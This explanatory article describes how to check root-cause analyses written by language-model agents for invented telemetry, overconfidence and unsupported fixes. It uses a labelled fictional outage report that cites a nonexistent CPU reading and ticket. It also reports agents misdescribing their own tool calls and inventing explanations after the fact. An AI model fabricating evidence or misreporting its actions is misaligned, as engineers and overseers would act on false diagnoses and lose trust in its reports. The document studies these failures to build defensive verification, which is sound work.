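# Checking root-cause analyses written by language models for overconfidence, unsupported recommendations and invented evidence

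## What a model-written root-cause analysis contains and how it can mislead

Root-cause analysis means tracing an observed failure back to the fault that started it, and the term also covers the resulting report. Engineers write these reports after outages so that they can repair the right thing and prevent the failure from recurring. They have begun to use language models for both the investigation and the writing. A model can produce a fluent report within minutes, but a reader cannot tell from the prose alone which statements are based on evidence in the model's input.

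Root-cause analyses vary in depth. In *SoK*, a survey of security agents, Khurana and Jain (2025) grade analyses of security incidents on five levels. At level one, the analyst only describes symptoms. At level two, the analyst names the faulty component, and at level three, the exact line of code, setting or rule. At level four, the analyst traces the whole mechanism from fault to symptom, and at level five, identifies the broader weakness that made the fault possible.

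Much of the research on model-written analyses concerns cloud software. A shop's website may consist of dozens of small programs, or services, that call one another over a network. When one fails, the services that depend on it fail too, and the alarm may go off several steps away from the fault. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) singles out this distance between symptom and cause as one reason such systems are hard to diagnose.

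### From an alert to a report

A root-cause analysis draws on telemetry, the records that a running system keeps about itself. Metrics are measurements over time, such as processor load or requests per second. Traces follow a request from service to service and time each call. Logs are lines of text that programs write as they run. *EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) explains that an investigator needs all three, because a fault that doesn't show up in one kind of telemetry can be obvious in another. For example, a program that is running out of memory may fill its log with messages about freeing memory without ever crossing a metric threshold.

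*How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) puts half an hour of telemetry from one set of enterprise systems at about 2 gigabytes, many times what a language model can take in at once. The model therefore works as an agent. At each step it calls a tool, such as a log search, and reads the result.

An investigation typically begins when an alert fires and the agent receives a description of the symptom and access to the telemetry. The agent writes down a thought (checkout is failing, so look at the services it calls), issues a query, and uses the result to choose the next query. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies 5,000 such investigations and breaks each one into rounds of thought, action and result. In the most accurate configuration, which paired the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 with an open-source research agent,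 an investigation took 31 rounds on average and about 1.5 million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. The investigation record is the saved copy of every query and result, which few readers of the final report will ever open.

After its last query, the model writes up its findings. In their set-up, Lu and colleagues instruct the model at this point to reason over the evidence it has collected, name the faulty service and map how the fault spread. The map may include links that no query confirmed.

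A root-cause analysis written by a model can include evidence that is missing from the record of the agent's investigation. The model writes the report as it writes any other text, by producing likely words one after another, and a likely paragraph about a database failure may well include a high processor reading that the agent never saw. Invented evidence can also appear earlier, during the investigation. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent allowed to work freely with raw telemetry may make up data points and field names.

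Some designers require a model to cite retrievable evidence for its claims. *Diviner* (2026) applies this rule to an agent that works on large-scale infrastructure, and leaves the final decision on any repair to people. Someone still has to check the agent's report, but the rule makes that much easier.

### A fictional incident and its report

The following incident is fictional. At an online shop, the share of checkout requests that fail rises from 0.2% to 18% at 14:05. An agent investigates, and its record contains these facts:

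- At 13:58 the payments service received release 2.8, which cut its database connection pool from 50 connections to 5.
- From 14:03 payments logged the message "pool exhausted".
- Database CPU, the load on the database's processor, stayed at 35%.

A connection pool is a fixed set of database connections that a program keeps open and lends to requests as they arrive. With five connections, a sixth simultaneous request has to wait, and it fails if it waits too long.

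The model's report reads:

> Payments logged pool exhaustion from 14:03. Database CPU reached 97% at 14:02. Incident INC-2217 had the same cause. The root cause was database overload (confidence 95%). I recommend doubling the database's size and restarting payments.

These few lines mix four kinds of statement, and each kind needs its own check.

The *observations* are statements of fact that somebody can look up, in this case the pool messages, the CPU reading and the earlier incident. The pool messages are in the record. The CPU reading contradicts the record, which shows 35%. The earlier incident is cited as INC-2217, but no such ticket exists.

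The *causal claim* is that database overload produced the checkout errors. This is an inference that depends on both the observations and the reasoning that connects them, so it can't be looked up in the logs.

The *stated confidence*, 95%, applies to the causal claim, not to the shop. It implies that about 19 in 20 claims made at that confidence are correct.

The *recommendations* are to double the database and restart payments. They are proposals for action, with costs of their own if someone follows them.

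The model writes all of this in the same even tone. A hurried engineer who checks only one line will probably check the first, find the pool messages in the log, and trust the rest.

### Three defects

*Invented evidence* is any nonexistent log line, measurement, tool result, past incident or document that the report cites. The 97% reading and INC-2217 are both examples.

*Overconfidence* is a stated confidence higher than the model's past accuracy justifies. Whether 95% is too high depends on how often the model's 95% claims are correct, so one incident can't settle it. The match between stated confidence and accuracy is called calibration. Still, there is good reason to suspect overconfidence here, because the argument for overload relies on a reading that no tool returned.

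An *unsupported recommendation* is a fix that does not follow from anything the agent observed. The database was not overloaded, so there was no reason to double it, and neither of the two proposed steps restores the pool to 50.

The fictional report has all three defects, but each can occur without the others. If the model had correctly blamed release 2.8 but still cited INC-2217 as a precedent, part of its evidence would be invented, and a reviewer who graded only the cause would give the report full marks. The model could also name the right cause and cite only genuine lines, but state 99% confidence when only 70% of the claims it makes with that confidence are correct. Or it could get the cause, the evidence and the confidence right and then recommend a bigger database, which nothing in its analysis supports.

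A recommended fix can also work when the diagnosis is wrong. If a new release caused an outage and the report blamed the database but recommended returning to the previous release, the outage would end and the team might never find out that the diagnosis was false.

Models often name the right cause without collecting the complete evidence for it. GPT-5 did this in 33.1% of cases on one test system and 29.4% on another, according to Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *Cloud-OpsBench*. *DataTrace* (2026) calls this pattern a "lucky guess".

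A report can name the wrong cause without having any of the three defects. For example, a model could cite only real log lines, give its best hypothesis a confidence of 40%, and recommend one more test before anyone touches the system. Even if the hypothesis turned out to be wrong, the report would have served its purpose. The validator (the program, second model or person checking the report) often cannot determine the true cause at the time of checking, but it can determine whether a log line exists.

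### How many teams rely on such reports

Splunk, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries for a report published in October 2026. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 62% of them frequently use AI agents to work out why their systems broke. A large majority say agents help them spot problems sooner, but 14% say recovery became slower after they adopted agents. Engineers use the term "verification tax" for the time they spend double-checking an agent's reasoning before they trust its answer.

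Although 85% of teams say it is important to detect when a model invents an answer, only 58% say they can do so reliably. In 38% of cases, the organization has not decided which team is responsible when an agent acts incorrectly.

*Splunk State of Observability 2026* (2026), a press release from Splunk's parent company, Cisco, reports that 56% of respondents cannot measure "AI workload metrics like LLM response quality". Pogorelec presents this as the share of professionals who cannot measure whether their diagnostic agents are right. But the press release's wording also covers chatbots and every other use of a language model, so the share for diagnostic agents alone could be higher or lower.

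The answers are also self-reports, and Splunk has a commercial interest in them. It sells tools for monitoring AI agents and a diagnostic agent called the "AI SRE" (site reliability engineer), which finds a probable root cause and builds a repair plan. A survey showing wide use and weak oversight could help Splunk sell both. The 62% is decent evidence that the practice is common, but probably not a precise measure of how common.

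In some systems, another AI agent reads the root-cause analysis before any person does. ITmedia's *AIにコードを書かせ放題で大丈夫？* (2026) describes a demonstration that Splunk gave with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at Splunk's conference in September 2026. One agent grouped the alerts and wrote the root-cause analysis, a second drafted a code change based on it, and a developer approved the change. In such a system, an invented measurement in the analysis can shape a code change before anyone has looked at it.

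### How often the diagnoses are right

Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) is a commonly used benchmark built from records of real software failures. It contains 335 failures from three enterprise systems, named Bank, Telecom and Market, and over 68 gigabytes of telemetry. Each case pairs a 30-minute window of telemetry with a plain-language question about one or more of three things: the component that failed, the reason, and the time the fault began.

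Scoring is all-or-nothing. Every requested item must match the answer key, the time must be within 60 seconds of the key's, and the number of causes must be right. If a question about the fictional shop asked for the service, reason and time, and the onset in the key was 13:58, a report with the right service and reason but a time of 14:03 would score zero.

The benchmark comes with its own agent, which writes and runs small programs over the raw telemetry. In January 2025, that agent had the best result, 11.3%, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models in the same agent have done only somewhat better. In the EviRCA study, Wang and colleagues measured 13.1% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 13.4% with Qwen3.7-Plus. Gopal and Krishnan got between 11.4% and 29.4% with GPT-5.2, depending on the system, which works out to 74 of the 335 cases, or 22%. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA*, a leaderboard page, lists a later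 frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, at 34.9%, though this figure is second-hand.

| Model | Set-up | Fully correct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenRCA's own agent | 11.3% | Microsoft |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | OpenRCA's own agent | 13.1% | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | OpenRCA's own agent | 13.4% | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenRCA's own agent | 22% | Gopal and Krishnan |
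| Claude Opus 4.6 | leaderboard entry | 34.9% | LLM Stats |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | EviRCA | 40.6% | Wang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | EviRCA | 43.9% | Wang and colleagues |

The last two rows use the same models as the second and third but a different set-up, and their scores are three times as high. In EviRCA, ordinary code first scans the telemetry and condenses each anomaly into a short "evidence card" with the component, the kind of resource, the time of onset and the supporting measurements. The model works only from these cards and a few fixed look-up tools, never the raw data. An accuracy figure therefore describes a model and its set-up together. Gopal and Krishnan saw a similar effect with GPT-5.2. Their own system's score on one half of the Market data rose from 14.1% to 35.9% when they gave it rules drawn from analyses of failures on the other half. Most of their scores come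 from single runs, so small differences between set-ups mean little.

The model often blames the wrong component even when it has good evidence. Among EviRCA's failures on single-fault cases, the faulty component was missing from the cards in only 22.5%, and in 35% the model chose a downstream service with more prominent symptoms. Such a report can be wrong even if every measurement it cites is real.

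OpenRCA is in some ways easier than real work. The agent gets the right half-hour, a closed list of possible components and reasons, and, in both of these studies, the number of faults to look for. An engineer at 14:05 can't be certain of any of these. But the scoring is stricter than real work, where an answer with the right service and a time two minutes off would still help. EviRCA recovered 54% to 56% of the individual items. No overall figure in the table is close to the 95% in the fictional report.

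The overall figures also hide large differences between systems. In *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) audited three families of benchmarks, including OpenRCA, because engineers often take the overall winner as a recommendation for their own system. The EviRCA study shows how this can mislead them. With Qwen3.7-Plus, a simple method that answers in one step from a sample of measurements beat OpenRCA's agent overall, 15.2% to 13.4%, but the agent won on the Bank system, 22.1% to 9.6%.

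Scores on other tests vary widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the right service in 90% of 500 cases in the study by Lu and colleagues, but naming a service is only the second of Khurana and Jain's five levels. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47% on Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA*, where models diagnose incidents on Kubernetes (software that runs programs across many machines). On *RCA Bench*, a test by Edge Delta, another monitoring vendor, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon scored a perfect 1.000 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.991.

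These models are newer than any in the OpenRCA table, so some of the gap may be real progress. But much of it must come from differences between the tests, because Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.925 on Edge Delta's benchmark and, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), 30% on ITBench-AA.

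## Splitting the report into claims and tracing each to the record

One paragraph of a root-cause analysis can contain a real log line, an invented measurement and a guess, so judging the paragraph as a whole is of little use. The validator first saves the investigation record. It then splits the report into single claims, labels each by kind, and attaches the evidence it depends on. This shows what someone would have to look up to check whether each claim is true.

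### What the investigation record must hold

For every tool call, the record should contain the exact query, the time window it covered, the raw result, and when the query ran.

The validator needs the exact query because an agent can misreport its own actions. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) mentions an agent that reported a search in the Montreal region when its tool call had gone to Ashburn. The query's time window matters most when a search finds nothing. In the fictional incident, a search for new releases between 14:00 and 14:10 would return an empty list, although payments had received release 2.8 at 13:58. Without the window, a reader could take the empty list to mean that nothing had changed. The validator also needs the raw result, because the agent may summarize it incorrectly. The record should include the time of the query as well, because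 telemetry can arrive late and the same search may return different lines at 14:06 and 14:30.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, adds to this list how each result affected the agent's later reasoning and actions. Usually only the agent can supply this information. In Vispute and Kadam's format, the agent writes down at each step why it chose the action, what it concluded from the result, and how the conclusion changed its plan. They acknowledge that an agent may invent a tidy explanation afterwards.

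Vispute and Kadam propose recording the queries and results independently of the agent. Separate programs would log every tool call, shell command and file change in a folder that the agent can read but not alter. A script would then compare these logs with the agent's own account and give the investigation a fidelity score between 0 and 1. The design is sensible, but they had only planned its evaluation when the paper was published.

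*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) uses signed receipts for the same purpose. The software that runs the tools issues a receipt for each call, with the tool's name, the number of results, the time, and hashes of the input and output. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes. The software signs each receipt with a key that the model never sees, so the model can't forge a receipt for a call that never happened. The validator still needs a saved copy of the output to read it, because a hash can only prove that nobody altered the copy.

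Gaps in the record weaken every later check. In the system that *From Structured Graphs to Unstructured Evidence* (2026) describes, the agent can reach the data only through five fixed tools, so if it names a component that no call returned, it made the name up. If an agent can also run shell commands, a missing entry might only mean that the logger missed a call. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) faced this problem in *LEDGER*, where the coding agent's logging may not catch every tool call. They keep the full transcript as the reference copy and flag any entry that their software doesn't recognize.

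A citation and a log can both be valid without belonging together, for example when a claim from one investigation points to evidence from another. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, tie each claim to the exact passage that supports it, the version of the source, and the run that produced the claim. Their system detected 1,275 of 1,280 deliberate swaps. When they kept citations and logs side by side without this tie, they caught only 18% of the swaps that moved a claim. An intact record can still contain an unsupported claim. The system rejected all 144 tampered records, but its simple word-matching test accepted all 16 claims that reused words from the source without following from it.

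### How finely to split the report

Most methods for splitting text follow FActScore (2023), which breaks a text into "atomic facts", checks each one against a source, and reports the share that the source supports. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives three criteria for a good split. Each claim must follow from the original text, the claims together must cover everything verifiable in it, and each must make sense by itself. For example, "It reached 97%" has to become something like "database CPU reached 97% at 14:02" to meet the last criterion.

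Splitting has no natural stopping point. The same paper gives the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which clearly contains two claims but could be split further, down to "California exists". It cites earlier studies that found that finer claims don't consistently improve fact-checking. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification (2025)* finds that the best claim size depends on the model that does the checking.

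In a root-cause analysis, a practical rule is to stop splitting a claim once a single check can settle it. "Payments logged pool exhaustion from 14:03" contains a service, a message and a time, but one log search covers all three. "Incident INC-2217 had the same cause" needs two checks, one that the ticket exists and one that it names that cause.

Splitting a report can also introduce errors. *TriQua* (2026) instructs its model to keep the word "not" inside the claim it belongs to. Otherwise "the database did not restart" could become a claim that it did, with the negation recorded separately. Like most fact-checking methods, *TriQua* also separates checkable statements from the rest of the text. A validator of incident reports should keep the rest too, because it can include recommendations, which are neither true nor false but can take down a service if someone follows them.

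### What is lost when a causal chain is cut up

A root-cause analysis describes how one event led to the next, and splitting it into separate claims can lose the order. Suppose a report reads: "Payments ran out of connections. The team then deployed release 2.8." Both events are in the record, so each claim would pass if checked separately. But the release came five minutes before the first pool message. The report makes the release look like a response to the fault, when it may have caused it.

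Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested this weakness on 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. They had a model retell each summary with the events in a false order, so that every event stayed true but the text implied a different causal story. FActScore did about as well as guessing at telling the true versions from the false ones, scoring 50.45 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. GPT-4o mini's best score was 64.23, when it judged the whole text at once. Newer and larger models would probably do better, but a checker that looks at each fact in isolation cannot detect a false order.

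The splitter can fix most of these problems by keeping the time in every claim about an event and writing each causal link as a separate claim. For example, "The smaller pool caused the exhaustion" is a claim that depends on two dated observations. Causal links need particular attention in long chains. *DataTrace* found that when more dependencies lay between symptom and cause, agents more often reached the right cause without inspecting the necessary evidence.

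*JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds such links into the investigation. Its system stores evidence, findings and hypotheses separately, linking evidence to the findings it supports and findings to the hypotheses they support or contradict. Each hypothesis has a few testable claims, which specialist agents mark as supported, contradicted or short of evidence. The system then ranks hypotheses by support minus contradiction. On 66 real incidents, a model judge scored its final answers 57.7 out of 100 and its reasoning 50.5. The same system without this structure scored 51.0 and 44.0. The structured system used about 40% more tokens and completed 62 cases instead of 65, which Bi and colleagues attribute to greater caution. The gain is modest, and the comparison system lacked other features besides the links.

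### Labelling claims and attaching evidence

The four kinds of statement in the fictional report can serve as labels, with two changes. Claims whose proof lies outside the investigation record, such as the one about INC-2217, get their own label, *citation*. The causal claim becomes a broader label, *inference*, which covers any conclusion drawn from other claims, including every link in a causal chain. The resulting five labels, *observation*, *citation*, *inference*, *confidence* and *recommendation*, are enough for most reports.

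Basu's scheme also includes claims of absence, a category worth adopting. A claim such as "There were no network errors" depends on a search that returned nothing, so the validator has to confirm that the result was empty and that the search covered the right place and time.

The model that wrote the report can also propose the labels and the evidence. Basu asks it to do so at the end of each answer, and reports that Claude models complied about 92% of the time, GPT-4 88% and open-weight models 85%. Basu's system treats an answer without labels as entirely ungrounded. But a model that complies can still get the labels wrong. *TRACER* (2026) lists common failures, including references to tool calls that don't exist, sentences with no evidence attached, and cases where a model cites one result but relied on another. For this reason, Kim and colleagues separate the log entries their software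 captured from a model's interpretation of them, such as a claim that an entry "supports" a conclusion.

### How GSAR scores a report

*GSAR* (Kamelhar, April 2026) combines these steps into one procedure and adds a score. It is for systems in which several specialist agents investigate an incident and a coordinating agent merges their findings into a report.

A model judge receives the report and the raw tool results, and splits the report into claims. For each claim, it records the text, the type of evidence, and a list of references. A reference may point to a field in a tool's output, a specialist's findings, a field in the original alert, or another claim.

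The type of evidence determines a claim's weight. A claim that matches a tool's output has a weight of 1.00, and one that rests on specific data has 0.95. Complementary findings get 0.85, negative evidence (a search that found nothing) gets 0.70, and inferences get 0.60. The other three types are claims drawn from the alert, a synthesis of findings, and general knowledge of the field, and their weights are between 0.60 and 0.90. Kamelhar presents the weights as expert judgment that each organization should adjust. None of the eight types covers a recommendation or a stated confidence.

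The judge then sorts the claims into four groups. *Grounded* claims are supported by the evidence, *ungrounded* claims have no support, and *contradicted* claims conflict with the evidence. *Complementary* claims add a different perspective without repeating or contradicting the grounded ones, such as a possible network problem alongside a confirmed processor overload.

Ordinary code, rather than the judge, calculates the score:

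S = (G + K) / (G + U + ρX + K)

G, U, X and K are the total weights of the grounded, ungrounded, contradicted and complementary claims. The factor ρ (rho) sets how much a contradiction counts and defaults to 0.5. S lies between 0 and 1, and a report with no claims gets 0.5.

Kamelhar's worked example has five claims. The claims about a processor reading (1.00) and a drop in requests (0.95) are grounded, and the claim about a possible network event (0.85) is complementary. A guess about a runaway job (0.60) is ungrounded, and the evidence contradicts the inference that the overload was brief (0.60). The score is 2.80 / 3.70, or 0.757.

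What happens next depends on the score:

| Score | Action | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 or more | Deliver the report unchanged | None |
| 0.65 to just under 0.80 | Rewrite the text from the same evidence | One model call |
| Below 0.65 | Revise the plan and send the specialists back | Typically 10 to 100 times a rewrite |

The system therefore rewrites the example to drop or soften the two weak claims. The judge can also abstain if the input is malformed or there is too little evidence. The system then gathers more evidence, as it does after a low score. By default, it can investigate up to two more times. If the report still falls short, the system delivers it but flags the shortfall.

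Arithmetic on the same example shows some odd effects of the formula. With ρ at 0.5, a contradicted claim carries only half the penalty of an unsupported one. If no evidence had addressed the length of the overload, the score would have been 0.70, lower than the 0.757 the report gets with evidence against the claim. Adding the network event, described in the example as only "plausible", raises the score from 0.684 to 0.757. If the rewrite deletes the contradicted claim, the score rises to 0.82 and the report passes. Kamelhar keeps contradictions in the formula to discourage this kind of omission, but the judge can't count a claim that is no longer in the text. The validator should therefore keep the claim list from the first draft.

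### How GSAR performed in tests

Kamelhar tested GSAR on FEVER, a public collection of short factual claims that people have labelled as supported, refuted or undecidable from Wikipedia. A single claim can't exercise a method built for whole reports, so in a harder version a model wrote a short summary around each claim, under instructions to include at least one confident statement that the evidence did not support. These are the results for 200 summaries:

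| Judge | Delivered | Rewritten | Investigated again | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 135 | 52 | 13 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 65 | 56 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49 | 71 | 80 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 84 | 92 | 0.60 |

About two-thirds of the deliberately flawed summaries went through unchanged with GPT-5.4 as judge, compared with 12% with Opus 4.7. Kamelhar attributes the difference to how strict each judge is, so a threshold of 0.80 doesn't mean the same thing for every model.

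Kamelhar also removed parts of the method one at a time. Removing the contradiction penalty let 11 to 29 more summaries pass, depending on the judge, while removing the complementary group let 12 to 49 fewer pass. Replacing the rewrite step with a new investigation added 52 to 84 investigations per 200 summaries. Each change had an effect in the same direction for all four judges, but this mostly follows from the formula, since removing a penalty can only raise a score. These tests confirm that the parts work as designed, but they can't show that the scores are right.

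GSAR does poorly in two other comparisons that bear more directly on accuracy. On single claims, with GPT-5.4 as judge, it placed 24% of the refuted claims in the contradicted group. RAGAS, an older method that scores the share of supported statements, caught 63% with the same judge, and HHEM, a small specialized classifier, caught all of them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GSAR, because HHEM was trained on FEVER and because a refuted claim that GSAR called ungrounded counted as a miss. The distinction still matters, because an engineer needs to respond differently to a claim that the evidence contradicts than to one that lacks evidence.

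In the second comparison, Opus 4.7 graded 50 results from each version of the test. On single claims, its grades tended to rise with GSAR's scores (a correlation of 0.53, where 1 means identical rankings). On the flawed summaries, which are closer to real reports, the correlation was −0.24. The sample was small and nearly all the grades were low, so the true figure may well be about zero. Even then, a higher GSAR score would not indicate a better summary.

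The experiments used no incident reports or human graders and only simulated the rewrites and new investigations, so it is unknown whether GSAR's loop improves a root-cause analysis. The claim format and the four groups are useful without the score, which is for now a weak basis for deciding which reports an engineer sees.

### Why an average can hide a fatal claim

Any score that averages over claims can also be high when the root cause is wrong. Suppose a report has nine observations that match tool outputs and one root cause that the evidence contradicts. GSAR would score it 9 / 9.3, or 0.97, and deliver it. The root cause is the most important claim in the report, but it is usually an inference and so has one of the lowest weights.

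In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) measured this effect by having GPT-4o write paragraph-long answers to questions and then falsify the most important piece of information in each. On questions with a single right answer, the average FActScore fell only from 82.6% to 76.6%. When they counted only the claims that a model had labelled vital to the question, the score fell from 72.8% to 48.7%.

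They also tried a simple alarm that flags an answer if any vital claim lacks support. It flagged 89.5% of the falsified answers, but also 45.0% of the unaltered ones. Some of those unaltered answers probably contained real mistakes, so the false alarm rate is lower than 45%, but likely still too high for automatic rejection. The alarm is better suited to deciding which reports a person should read first.

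The vital claims in a root-cause analysis are easier to identify than those in a general answer. They are the stated cause, the observations it depends on, and the recommended action. A validator should report the result for each of these separately, and correct minor claims should not offset a failure in any of them.

### The claim table for the fictional report

The online shop's report has five sentences, which split into eight claims:

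| No. | Claim | Kind | Evidence it depends on | Check it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payments logged pool exhaustion from 14:03 | Observation | Saved search of the payments log | Find the messages and the time of the first one |
| 2 | Database CPU reached 97% at 14:02 | Observation | Saved CPU measurements | Compare the value with the raw result for that minute |
| 3 | Incident INC-2217 exists | Citation | Ticket system | Look up the number |
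| 4 | INC-2217 had the same cause | Citation | Text of the ticket | Read which cause the ticket gives |
| 5 | Database overload caused the checkout failures | Inference | Claims 1, 2 and 4 | Test whether the evidence supports this cause over its rivals |
| 6 | Claim 5 has a 95% chance of being right | Confidence | The model's past claims at 95% | Compare with the share that proved correct |
| 7 | The team should double the database's size | Recommendation | Claim 5 | Ask whether this would remove the cause, and at what cost |
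| 8 | The team should restart payments | Recommendation | No reason given; possibly claim 1 | Ask what a restart would change, and what it could break |

The validator reconstructed the evidence listed for claim 5, because the report doesn't state which facts led to its conclusion. The report also doesn't explain how an overloaded database would have used up the connections in the payments pool. The validator should note this gap next to claim 5 rather than add the missing step to the table, because every claim there must follow from the report's own text.

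The fourth column also determines the order in which the validator checks the claims. Claims 1 to 4 come first, because claim 5 depends on them and claims 6 and 7 depend on claim 5. If the CPU reading were wrong, the validator would have to recheck the stated cause, the confidence in it and the recommendation for a larger database, but not the pool messages in claim 1.

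## Detecting invented logs, metrics and tool results

The first two claims in the table, about the pool messages and the database's CPU, describe telemetry. One search isn't enough to check them, because such claims can be false in several ways and a check that finds one kind of error may miss another.

### Five ways telemetry evidence can be false

A report on the shop's outage could contain any of these errors, but only the CPU reading comes from the fictional report. The others are extra examples.

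| Defect | Example | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The item does not exist | The report quotes a "deadlock detected" message that no service logged | Look up the message |
| The item exists with another value, time or component | The report gives database CPU as 97%, but telemetry shows 35% | Compare every detail with the raw result |
| The agent treats an imagined tool result as real | The report describes a connection test that the agent never ran | Compare the report with the tool calls |
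| The agent misreads a true result | The agent takes a CPU reading of 35% to mean 35% above normal | Read the raw result together with the metric's definition |
| The agent's own faulty test produces the symptom | The agent tests the wrong port and reports that the database refuses connections | Check the test's settings and repeat it with the right ones |

An invented result does the most damage early in an investigation, because the agent may base real queries on it. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) includes an example from outside incident diagnosis. At step seven, an agent answered a question from memory and got it wrong. At step eight, it used that answer to search for nearby charging stations. A reviewer who checked only step eight would have found nothing wrong, because the search was real.

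*AgentRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed agent runs, uses a checklist to separate invention from misreading. For invention, the reviewer has to identify the exact claim or value that the agent invented, altered or left out, and confirm that the agent relied on it for an action or conclusion. The second requirement excludes harmless wording. For misreading, the reviewer looks for reasoning that the agent drew from a particular tool output, including reasoning based on only part of that output.

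### When the agent's own test creates the symptom

In the Cloud-OpsBench study, Wang and colleagues describe an agent that tests whether a service accepts connections but uses the wrong port (the number that identifies where a service listens). Even a healthy service doesn't answer on ports it doesn't use, so the connection really does fail. The agent may mistake this failure for a symptom of the production system and base a wrong diagnosis on it. Wang and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate kinds of error, so the examples don't show how common this one is.

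If an agent runs a test with the wrong port number in the query, the mistake passes most checks because the test did run, the failure is in the record, and the report may quote it correctly. So the validator has to check the query as well as the result.

A refused connection can also be good evidence. In another of their cases, a login service was configured to reach its database on port 34001, but the database accepted connections on port 3306. The agent tested port 34001, failed to connect, and correctly blamed the configured port. But it never looked up which port the database used, so it hadn't confirmed the mismatch.

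To tell these cases apart, the validator needs to know which port the agent tested, which port the calling service is configured to use, and which port the other service listens on. If the agent tested a port that the calling service doesn't use, the failed test is irrelevant to the outage. If the tested and configured ports match but the other service listens on a different one, the configuration is wrong. If all three match and the connection still fails, there is probably a real fault in the service or the network. A test with an expired password, or from a network that the database blocks, can mislead in the same way.

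### The checks in order

The validator first looks up the cited item in the investigation record. If it isn't there, the validator searches the telemetry itself, because a log line may exist even though the agent never retrieved it. In that case, the claim is true but the agent had no evidence for it.

Next, the validator compares the value, unit, time and component with the raw result. Many mismatches are conversion errors. Wang and colleagues note in the EviRCA study that OpenRCA's files record time in units ranging from seconds to milliseconds. *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) found timestamp errors in 23.3% of 1,675 investigations, mostly because of time zones. The validator should therefore convert everything to one unit and one time zone before comparing. If a time is wrong by a whole number of hours, the agent probably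 converted it incorrectly rather than inventing the event.

The third check is to rerun the query, which shows whether the result can be reproduced and lets the validator correct a wrong port or time window. The validator should rerun only queries that read data, because repeating a restart or a configuration change could cause a new outage.

Finally, the validator compares the report with the record of the agent's tool calls, which should contain a matching call for every test the report describes. The validator can also check that any service name or address in a query came from the alert, an earlier result or a list of known components. This second check would have exposed the search for charging stations, because its starting point did not come from an earlier result.

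A program can do all of this without a model once someone has put each claim into fields for the component, metric, value, unit and time. A person or a model judge still has to decide what a result means, because a program can't do that reliably.

### Testing the 97% reading

Claim 2 in the fictional report is that database CPU reached 97% at 14:02. The validator finds the saved CPU query, which shows 35% for that minute, and then checks for explanations other than invention. The metric is already a percentage of the whole processor, so the units don't explain the difference. No other minute or service has a reading of 97%, so the model didn't copy a real number from the wrong place.

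The saved value could still be an average that hides a short peak. For example, six readings taken ten seconds apart, one of 97% and five of 22.6%, average 35%. The validator therefore reruns the query, asking for the highest reading in each minute, and gets 36% for 14:02. None of the agent's other tool calls returned 97% either.

The validator marks claim 2 as contradicted and writes the true value next to it. Claim 1 passes the same checks. The database could still have been overloaded in another way, such as by slow disks, but the CPU reading doesn't support that conclusion.

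### What defeats these checks

Companies delete old logs to save storage, so a query that returned lines during an outage may return none a month later. An empty result doesn't show that the agent invented anything. A restart or log lines that arrive late can also change the result. The validator should first compare the report with the saved result of the original query and treat a rerun as additional evidence.

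Saving tool results can take little storage. For Cloud-OpsBench, Wang and colleagues stored an average of 599 tool responses per case for one test system and 1,708 for the other, which took up 3.46 and 8.75 mebibytes. A production system would need more space. Saved results also cover only the queries that somebody ran beforehand. Cloud-OpsBench returns an error or an empty result for any other query, and a validator could mistake an empty result for proof that an event never happened.

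Simple text matching can fail when a report paraphrases the logs. If the report says that payments "ran out of connections", a program searching for those words will miss the "pool exhausted" messages. The simplest remedy is to require the model to quote the log line and give its timestamp. For averages, totals and percentages, the model should have to state the formula and the time window so that the program can recalculate the figure from the raw data.

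Claims that something is absent are harder to check, because there is no record to look up. *Agent Mesh* (2026), which describes software for delegating work between agents, lists several diagnoses that the software's developers later withdrew. One was that a retry mechanism was missing, but measurements showed that it existed and had executed twice in that run. It helps to search the same place and time for something that should be there. For example, if a search for errors in the payments log returns nothing, the validator can search for ordinary payment messages. If those are missing too, the service may have stopped logging, or the query may be wrong.

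The record can also be incomplete. *Hearsay* (2026), an audit of the records that agent software writes, found that 33 of 395 records would mislead a reader, mostly because they were missing tool calls. One coding agent, SWE-agent, accounted for 31 of the 33.

In another of its experiments, a program between the tools and the agent reported a failed test as a pass, both to the model and in the record. A report based on that result would have matched the record. Only a separate log of requests to the operating system showed the true outcome.

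### How often diagnostic agents invent or misread telemetry

Kim and colleagues published the largest count for OpenRCA in February 2026. They ran the benchmark's own agent on all 335 cases with each of five models. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, first read the runs to identify kinds of failure, then answered yes-or-no questions about each run. The researchers verified every classification.

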